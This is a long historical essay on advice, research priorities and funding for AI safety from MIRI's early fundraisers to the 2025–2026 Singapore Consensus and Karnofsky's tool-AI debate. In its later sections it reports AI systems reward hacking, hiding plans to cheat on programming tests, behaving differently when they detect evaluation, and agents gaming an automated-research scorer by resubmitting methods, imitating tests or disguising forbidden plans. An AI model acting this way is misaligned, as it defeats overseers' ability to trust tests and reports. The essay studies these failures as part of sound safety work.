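1. Research on safe AGI. Friendly AI was one of many proposed designs, and researchers disagreed about which were the most promising.
2. Research on AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it cannot act freely on the outside world. A superintelligence might think its way out of anything that people could design.
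3. Promoting AI safety, by writing about it and persuading researchers to care about it.
4. Regulating AGI, or not. Some writers had called for regulation, and readers who agreed could petition their governments. Others opposed it, including Ben Goertzel and his colleague Joel Pitt.
5. Accelerating AGI, or not. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, also of the Institute, wanted safety research to advance faster than capability research. Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI would be safest if it came soon.
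6. Accelerating brain emulation, or not. Participants in a 2011 workshop concluded that this would probably increase the risk from AI, while the neuroscientist Randal Koene thought emulation was safer than trying to build safe AGI. Brain emulation later became a minor specialism that few lists of priorities included.
7. Banning AGI and better hardware, or not. Joy had proposed relinquishment, and Anthony Berglas had suggested that people stop developing more powerful computers. Muehlhauser doubted that their supporters could overcome the economic and military incentives.
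8. Fostering good values in the people who build AGI, perhaps with training or technology for moral enhancement. Moral enhancement remained mainly a subject for philosophers and never became standard advice on AI risk.
9. Cognitive enhancement, in case people are not intelligent enough to make AGI safe. It might also speed up dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky returned to the idea in the 2020s, as something to pursue during a halt to AI development.

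Muehlhauser forgot safety promotion in the first draft of his list and added it later. The omission is odd, because persuasion was one of the two things he asked of general readers. One reader called safety promotion a clear winning strategy that could do almost no harm. Another was less sure, because persuading AI researchers that AGI is dangerous requires telling them how powerful it could be. The researchers already expect their own work to be safe, so they may believe only the part about power and try harder to build AGI.

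People at a rationality camp that the Institute ran in 2011 had tried to calculate what persuasion was worth. In their model, one researcher, in effect chosen at random, makes the breakthrough that leads to AGI, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10%, guessed that 100 good papers would win over 30% of researchers, and allowed $100,000 for each paper. Spending $10 million would then lower the risk by three percentage points, or three billionths per dollar. With seven billion people alive, that comes to about 21 lives per dollar. (The write-up gave a little over two, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

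According to the write-up, the result was so large that it cast doubt on the model. The model's weakest assumption is that caution is enough. A cautious researcher who does not know how to make AGI safe can only decline to build it, and a less cautious one may build it later.

For readers who wanted to fund direct work, Muehlhauser suggested the Institute and FHI, which did safety research and probably most of the promotion. He knew of no group pushing for AGI to be regulated or banned. The formula for neglectedness is undefined when nobody is spending anything. A donor could have taken the absence of such groups as a chance to found one, or as a sign that nobody had a workable plan. One commenter saw no point in discussing what large groups should do when readers had no influence over them. Another replied that government officials might read the article.

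### Volunteers, fellows and donors

The Institute also offered places to people who wanted to help. In the summer of 2009 it had brought 15 readers of Less Wrong, a discussion site about rationality, to a house in Santa Clara, California. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) opened the programme year-round. Fellows received room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other stipend. They wrote academic papers on decision theory and AI risk, edited a forecasting website, and produced articles and videos for the public. Salamon wanted managers, lawyers and web designers as well as brilliant mathematicians. She urged people to apply even if they doubted that they were good enough, because an extra application took little time to read and missing a good candidate would be a serious loss.

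Volunteers were asked to do smaller jobs. The *MIRI Call for Volunteers* (2010) invited students who wanted to donate but had no money to proofread papers, translate web pages, or hold monthly dinner parties to find new supporters. In 2011 Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, added more tasks in *Useful Things Volunteers Can Do Right Now*, such as collecting past predictions about AI or finding out how much the American government had spent on machine ethics. He also needed someone to show fashion photographs of three people from a rationality camp to five straight women and record which they preferred.

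He posted the tasks publicly because volunteers who agreed to do something rarely did it. In the discussion that followed, someone estimated that a commercial service would translate the Institute's FAQ for about $1,200. For work like this, a donation was more reliable than a promise of help.

In the first of the Institute's fundraisers, which ran until the end of February 2010, donors could pay for particular papers, but most of the money came from people who let the Institute decide how to spend it. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post by a supporter, quoted the budget for one paper as $5,960, made up of $1,400 for travel and conference costs and $4,560 for 1.9 months of a researcher's time, at $2,400 a month. The campaign reached its target of $100,000, of which $78,455 went to the general fund, according to a total in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010).

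Many of the proposed papers eventually appeared in some form, but much later than planned. The Institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on them, including through the fellowships. An outside author never delivered a paper on why philanthropists should support work on AI risk.

The next campaign had a larger target. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match donations of up to $125,000 until 20 January 2011. MIRI announced in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) that donors had given the full amount, which with the match raised $250,000 for the year's operations. In the comments on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), people reported gifts from £10 to $13,200, including $100 from "a poor college student".

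One donor there gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account. Others argued whether this was rational. Someone who gives away all their savings and then loses their job may also lose their home and be unable to give anything later. This donor had investments, a secure job and family who could help, so the risk was small, but the same gift would have been reckless for many who read about it.

MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) offered another round of matched donations, to fund research and the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. At the end of the year, Louie Helm appealed for more donations in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. A reader objected that the charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded, had interviewed the Institute and found that it had no immediate plans for new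 money. Muehlhauser replied that the interview was out of date and that the Institute had since published a strategic plan. Another reader pointed out that the first item among the plans, the Summit, usually paid for itself, so an extra donation would make no difference to it.

### A student and a programmer

Suppose that a mathematics student with no savings read the 2012 list. She would start with meta-work, such as learning more mathematics before attempting original research, and perhaps running a Less Wrong group. She could also help with strategy by finding sources for the Institute's papers. To avoid postponing everything else, she would give $15 a month to strategy or direct work.

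The programmer would keep his job and might give away $10,000 a year. If he sent it to the Institute or FHI for research, he would already be supporting strategy and direct work. If he spent it on building the community, he would add the $15 a month.

At the Institute's 2009 price of $2,400 for a month of research, his $10,000 would pay for about four months and her $180 for about two days. If she spent three summer months as a Visiting Fellow, though, she would contribute nearly as much time as he paid for. A student needs more supervision than an experienced researcher, and the Institute would have to house and feed her. But $2,400 a month was very little for a skilled researcher, so his money might have bought less than four months.

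Real readers were in similar positions. In a comment on Salamon's call, a Swedish programmer said he had spent five weeks of his holiday at the 2009 summer programme. He had since returned and apparently found a software job near San Francisco, partly to earn money for donations and partly to join the Institute's projects. A pupil in their last year of high school, commenting on the 2012 list, could not choose between AI risk and health charities. The health charities could give a cost per life saved, but the pupil could not tell whether any effort on AI was helping. Someone suggested a call with 80,000 Hours.

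### Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted AGI to be Friendly, but they wanted people to start building it. They were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that the Institute had helped to found before it came to prefer closed development. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they argued that nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI. A proof would require advances in several branches of mathematics, possibly a complete theory of physics, and an exact definition of Friendliness, even though moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. They therefore looked for ways to improve the odds of a Friendly outcome.

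Some of their proposals were about how to design and teach an AGI. They advised developers to give it several kinds of ethical understanding, from abstract reasoning to empathy, and to teach it in stages, as people teach children, because it would gain little from lessons on abstract ideas such as justice before it had learned simpler ones such as sharing. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog's characters inside a video game. They also wanted the AGI to have a few stable top goals and derive its other goals from these, since they thought human motivation was too inconsistent to copy.

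Their other proposals would keep the AGI in close contact with people and with other AGIs. They wanted it to improve itself slowly at first and to consult people as it did so, an approach they described as almost the opposite of boxing. They also wanted to connect it to the "Global Brain", their term for humanity together with its computers and the Internet, so it could learn from a wide range of people. New online tools would help people with opposing views agree on the values the AGI should have. These tools would be modelled on a method of discussion that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully. They also proposed a community of AGIs with similar ethics that could correct any member that went wrong, but admitted that this would fail if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

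Their last two proposals were to advance AGI software and AGI ethics together, and to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human intelligence that would watch over the world and stop anyone from building more advanced AGI until people were ready. They saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but did not know how such a system could come to power ethically.

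#### Open development

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open projects to secret ones. They distrusted small groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and they thought a secret project could have a traitor or be taken over by force. In an open project, they argued, anyone could look for mistakes in the code. They accepted that terrorists could copy the code, but said that terrorists had made little use of the many dangerous technologies already described in public, apparently because few of them had the necessary skills. They called their preference an intuition and said that nobody could weigh the risks rigorously.

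The argument about finding mistakes is strong for programs that people write and can read. It is weaker for a large model that acquires its abilities in training, because outsiders can have all its weights and still not know what it will do. The argument about skills depends on AGI remaining hard to use, but a capable AGI might supply the skills that a terrorist lacks.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban on AGI was unlikely. They expected an "AGI Sputnik moment" to convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI was close. Some countries might then want a ban, but others would go ahead for the benefits, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. An earlier ban would have to separate AGI from the ordinary AI that companies and armies already relied on. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a definite test for progress towards AGI, so Goertzel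 and Pitt did not expect a government to write one into law. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, they feared that a failed ban would leave AGI to less careful developers.

#### Why sooner

They urged haste because computers and programming tools were improving. The same ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032, so starting early would give people time to study each new system and revise their ethical theories. If serious work began only when computers were much faster, developers who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

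Yudkowsky had also worried about growing computing power, but the Institute did not conclude that everyone should work on AGI. The disagreement is about whether people can learn to make AGI safe without building something close to it, and about who benefits from early progress. A careless developer with a faster computer in 2022 could still use ideas that an open project published in 2012, so starting early does not by itself keep progress slow.

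Goertzel and Pitt had a good point about the value of practical experience, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working systems. But they were too confident when they wrote that practical work on AGI was "in no danger of outpacing associated ethical theorizing". Companies have since built far more capable systems, mostly by methods other than OpenCog's, and ethical theory has not kept up.

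## The appeal to AI researchers, 2014 to 2016

Until 2014, most of this advice reached people who already shared its premises, such as the readers of Less Wrong and Muehlhauser's 2012 list. Over the next two years, the advisers turned to the scientists who were building AI. These scientists had the skills for the technical work, but many regarded superintelligence as science fiction, so the advisers had to describe the problem in terms the scientists would accept.

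### What Bostrom recommended in *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain decisive power over the future, so its makers would have to learn to control it before building it. In 2002 he had wanted superintelligence early, but he now put more weight on having time to prepare.

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about what people should do, Nick Bostrom pointed out that a discovery does good only by arriving earlier than it otherwise would have. If a mathematician proves a theorem ten years before anyone else would, the world gains ten years' use of it, which may be worth little. A superintelligence could presumably settle many old questions in mathematics and philosophy, so he suggested that some of the people working on them switch to questions that need answers before it arrives.

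He wanted this work to be useful under many different assumptions, because well-meant efforts can do harm. He also wanted people with different views to see the case for it, and he wanted extra effort on it to make a real difference. Making people kinder, for example, would be good under almost any assumptions, but nobody knows how to do it.

Bostrom thought two kinds of work met these conditions best. The first was strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could change the aim of a plan and not just its details. Someone campaigning to speed up AI might, for example, find a good argument for slowing it down. The second was building capacity by attracting money and people to the problem. He cared a lot about who the early supporters were, because they would have to change course when they met a better argument.

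He also recommended that researchers make progress on technical safety and spread good practice among their colleagues. He wanted them to commit publicly to safety, and to the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He admitted that a pledge would not make a dangerous technology safe, but hoped that it might gradually influence those who took it.

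Strategic analysis and capacity correspond closely to the strategy work and meta-work on Muehlhauser's list. Bostrom's conditions explain why the direct work had shrunk. Muehlhauser had written "Or not?" after regulating, accelerating and banning AGI, and a proposal that many informed people expect to do harm cannot meet those conditions. Political action nearly always meets opposition, so the conditions favour research and recruitment, which few people oppose.

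### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and specialists in risk at a private conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The Institute and Jaan Tallinn paid for it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). A week later the Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that it reliably does what people want and leaves society better off.

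The letter suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty, and refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or existential risk, or propose any law, donation or delay. A scientist who signed it agreed that the field should grow, but did not have to accept anything in Bostrom's book.

By 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They included all three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, also signed, and the list came to include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The total eventually passed 11,000. Galef (2015), in *AI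 Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for the Institute and stressed that top researchers from industry and academia supported it.

Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Goertzel also signed, despite their disagreements since 2003. So did LeCun, who later dismissed the idea that AI threatened human survival. The text was broad enough for all four to sign and committed them to little, but it made the subject respectable.

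#### The research priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described the research in an article with the same title as the letter. Their short-term topics began with economics, including which jobs AI would automate first and whether a basic income would help people who lost their work. They listed privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for accidents under law and ethics. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude for the lives saved.

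They divided the computer science into four parts:

- Verification = proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity = making sure that those requirements do not lead to unwanted behaviour.
- Security = preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control = keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Verification proves that an AI system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. This proof does not establish validity, because the system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Its programmers should have asked for a clean floor. They could prove that the robot followed its instructions, but not that the instructions expressed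 what they wanted, because "desirable" has no formal definition of its own.

The long-term topics came under the same four headings but concerned systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. They included proofs about systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves, ways for an AI to learn human values by watching people, and designs for systems that would not resist being switched off. Much of this came from MIRI's research programme and was now published in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main American association of AI researchers.

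Russell and his colleagues argued that a modest investment makes sense if the chance of such systems is more than negligible, as it does with home insurance. Sceptics could accept this without believing that the systems were near. Russell and his colleagues also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is persuasive, but it supports only modest spending, and somebody who thinks disaster likely would want far more.

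Russell and his colleagues described their priorities as examples and did not rank them, despite the title. They also objected to critics calling their agenda "anti-AI", a label that could have put off the scientists they wanted to recruit.

#### The grants

According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk announced on 15 January 2015 a $10 million donation for research of this kind, to be administered by the Future of Life Institute. In July the Institute announced its first 37 grants, worth about $7 million in total and chosen from nearly 300 applications. Musk paid for most of them, and Open Philanthropy also contributed. The size of this first programme is sometimes given as $10 million, but the Institute did not spend the whole donation at once.

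The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre that Bostrom would lead. The other 36 averaged about $150,000 each. They supported work on learning human preferences, explaining the decisions of AI systems, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons, as well as a project at MIRI. Five years earlier, the Singularity Institute had celebrated raising $100,000 in a campaign.

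### Five problems for experiments

A machine-learning researcher could agree with the 2015 letter and still not know what experiment to run. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered specific ones. The six of them worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion speculative and imprecise, so they wrote about accidents with the methods of the day. Their main example was a robot that cleans an office:

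- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
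- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considered how a programmer might solve each of its problems, and where the obvious solutions fail. To prevent side effects, for example, a programmer could penalise a robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing the room too. The programmer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

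Another option is to penalise the robot for having the power to change things. A standard measure of this power, called empowerment, is based on how much information the robot's actions can carry about the future state of the world. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes can only be pressed or left alone, so it counts as only one bit despite its large effect. The penalty might also lead the robot to smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later.

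Amodei and colleagues proposed testing such ideas in simulation. Researchers would give a program a simple task in a room with different fragile obstacles each time, and see whether it learned to avoid them without specific instructions. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds that tested for several of these failures. A student could now work on AI safety and publish at an ordinary conference without mentioning superintelligence.

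This approach left out harm that does not begin with a technical mistake. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe matched three of the five definitions with a real case each. They argued that the definitions described part of what had gone wrong but missed social and organisational causes.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In 2012 a reader of Muehlhauser's list worried that warnings might encourage researchers to build AGI. The founding of OpenAI gives this worry some support. Musk, one of its founders, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and attended the Puerto Rico conference. In February 2015 Sam Altman, another founder and then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

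That May, Altman proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk in an email that later became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI opened in December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founders said in their announcement that, once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

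DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The 2015 email is better evidence than the 2023 tweet because Altman wrote the email while he was deciding what to do. By 2023 Yudkowsky was one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and Altman may have been teasing him in the tweet. But even a sincere account of someone's motives cannot establish what would have happened otherwise. That depends on whether the same people would have built AI elsewhere and whether the new laboratories made their rivals move faster.

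People usually reply that the laboratories would have appeared anyway, and much of the record supports this. Google hired Hinton in 2013 and bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Facebook set up its own AI laboratory between the two, all before Bostrom's book came out. Ilya Sutskever was already doing similar research at Google before he co-founded OpenAI. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

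The reply is much weaker on timing. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. It launched a rival within four months. OpenAI therefore seems to have hastened the commercial race, even though it was founded partly out of fear of AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it sped up the race.

Safety research also contributed directly to AI products. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips of its movements and asking which looked better. The robot needed about 900 answers. The method was meant to help people supervise AI on tasks whose goals are hard to define. OpenAI later used a version of it to make its language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into products.

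The outreach may still have been worthwhile. With 20 years until AGI, 100 safety researchers would do 2,000 years of work. If outreach tripled their number but brought AGI forward by five years, they would do 4,500. With 300 researchers, the total would fall below 2,000 only if AGI arrived in less than seven years. This calculation overstates the case for outreach, though, because governments would also lose time to prepare, and a race encourages companies to skip precautions.

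Surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues suggest that opinion among AI researchers changed. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. AI also improved greatly over those years, so the letter and the book can explain only part of the change.

### The priorities ten years later

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore and agreed on a new list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Russell and Max Tegmark, who had both worked on the 2015 priorities, were on the planning committee. The participants kept the 2015 concerns with verification, validity, security and human control.

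Some of the behaviour that researchers had feared had now been observed. Russell and his colleagues had thought that very capable systems might manipulate their own rewards. The participants in Singapore could cite a system that wrote "let's hack" while looking for ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

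There had been less progress on proofs. In the 2025 list, the participants still recommended formal verification, but they accepted that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced models would behave. They gave much more space to testing. One of their three main areas, risk assessment, covered ways to measure what a model can do, including whether it can help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological attack. They also called for research on interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. The mathematics of ideal reasoning had been prominent among the long-term topics of 2015, but the 2025 list covered it in part of a single paragraph.

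Autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and policies to address job losses were no longer included. The participants had excluded policy research from the start, so the omission does not mean they considered these subjects unimportant. They were also writing for competing governments and companies, and they pointed out research that rivals could safely share, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

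A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its main change was to add societal resilience as a fourth area alongside risk assessment, development and control. Resilience means preparing society for failures and misuse that are not prevented, for example by repairing vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The participants thought prevention was falling short, partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove most of these models' safeguards, and the participants estimated that the models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

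The participants also worried about the tests themselves, because some models can now detect when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, found this so often in a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of alignment.

They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. The advice of 2015 was seriously limited in this respect, because the letter asked scientists to find out how to make AI safe but did not ask anyone to make companies apply the findings.

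### AI systems as safety researchers

The 2015 appeal assumed that people would do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how much of that research AI could do. Teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking, which was one of the five problems from 2016. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the results to choose the next method.

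A separate program scored each method on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. The program combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and none on a third gets zero, although its ordinary average would be about 27%. This stopped the agents from doing well on some tests while neglecting others. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

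The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team would cost about $130 for that time, excluding the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

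Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. But agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This is some evidence that the agents did not need experienced people to tell them where to look, at least for faults that a test can measure.

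In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor that confirmed these cases also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots and missed other cases.

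In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it were not trying to sabotage it. They argued that much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check, so automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe.

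Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that already had public tests. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, let AI search for methods, and then refine the best ones. This leaves people with some of the hardest judgements, because the agents have nothing to improve if nobody has thought to test for a fault.

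## Advice to donors and the growth of funding

In 2012 the usual advice to donors worried about AI was to support the Singularity Institute or FHI. The best-known objection came from Holden Karnofsky, who later led a funder that gave the field far more than the Singularity Institute had ever raised.

### Karnofsky's case against the Institute

Karnofsky wrote on the blog of his charity evaluator, GiveWell (2010), that it was a shame many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the Institute's staff discussed why so few impressive people endorsed its mission. They named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as people who did, and said Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas without finding one.

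Karnofsky set out his full case on Less Wrong in 2012. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built a superintelligence with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The argument might be flawed, since cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. The AI's picture of the world might also be wrong in a way that appeared only after the AI had greatly changed the world. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one left no room for experiments.

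He thought there was a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, and described it as working in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, using a fixed set of data.
2. Show the user that action and its likely consequences.

An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always choose which version to write, and he expected AGI to work as a tool because almost all software did. He thought a very capable tool could help people design a safe agent, making earlier theories of Friendliness unnecessary. When told that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, he answered that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so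 the remedy was security against such people.

He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, but if it had one, he expected it to increase the risk, because the Institute encouraged people to build agents.

The Institute's record also worried him. Its supporters claimed special insight into rationality, but he saw no successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations to support this. The staff published little and seemed to spend more time on Less Wrong and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

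Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the Institute had almost no chance of success. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people is worth ten lives on average. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, and so did Yudkowsky, who had named it Pascal's mugging. Anyone can invent such numbers, so a donor who accepted this reasoning would have to pay whoever promised the most.

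Karnofsky suggested that people who still wanted to reduce existential risk use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets donors set money aside now and recommend grants later. He thought this would help the Institute's mission more than a gift to the Institute, because it would give the staff a reason to improve.

### The Institute's replies

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that building a superhuman tool would take much the same expertise as building an agent. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action, but no program can do that for a hard problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 30 years to show that some positions take 20 moves and to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20. A tool that planned better than people would have to do research like this and write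 its own code, and its makers would need to know what it was really searching for.

He did not think showing the plan to a person would make it safe. A chess computer chooses a move by searching through billions of positions, and nobody can check by eye that a recommended DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. The programmers might make the tool favor plans that people can understand, but it would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the user. If it gave more weight to the outcome than to the user's understanding, it might give a false explanation because acting on it would produce that outcome.

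Yudkowsky also said that software does not usually wait for human approval before acting. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares automatically, because a human decision would be too slow or would add too little.

Muehlhauser pointed out that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He accepted many of the complaints about management and unclear writing. He said the Institute had done little research because a proper team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, and the Institute first had to find supporters. He thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, and that the reforms needed money.

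In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser recalled that he called the Institute's advisers when he took over, and most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Some readers doubted that the Institute's improvements had required more money, since a beginner's guide to running nonprofits already covered many of them. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could.

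Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were closer to the truth about agents. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky would have expected, but companies soon turned them into agents that write software and use computers, because customers will pay for finished work. Karnofsky's two steps are also hard to separate in a system that learns to plan during training, since no programmer wrote the planning as separate code. But he was right that safety would depend on experiments.

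### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject had experts. Few of the people with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute, so he supposed that the rest had strong arguments against it and had not bothered to publish them. His best guess was that these arguments resembled his own point about tools.

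He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against the Institute. Some were not interested, and others were afraid of looking unserious.

The publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tested Karnofsky's old view. He had skimmed the book beforehand and found its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer, so he would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not count the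 broadly worded open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This method might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. The Institute, by then called MIRI, had become better organised too.

All this was good evidence that the experts had no secret refutation, but weaker evidence that the danger was real, because experts who had hardly thought about the question could not confirm the answer. Karnofsky concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that in future he would give less weight to the silence of recognised experts and more to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. This made him quicker to notice neglected problems but more dependent on the judgement of a small community.

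### The 2016 case for making AI a priority

Karnofsky announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority at Open Philanthropy, and judged it by importance, neglectedness and tractability.

On importance, he was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He thought the stakes were high enough to make it important even at these odds. Twenty years counted as urgent for a philanthropist because building a new field can take that long.

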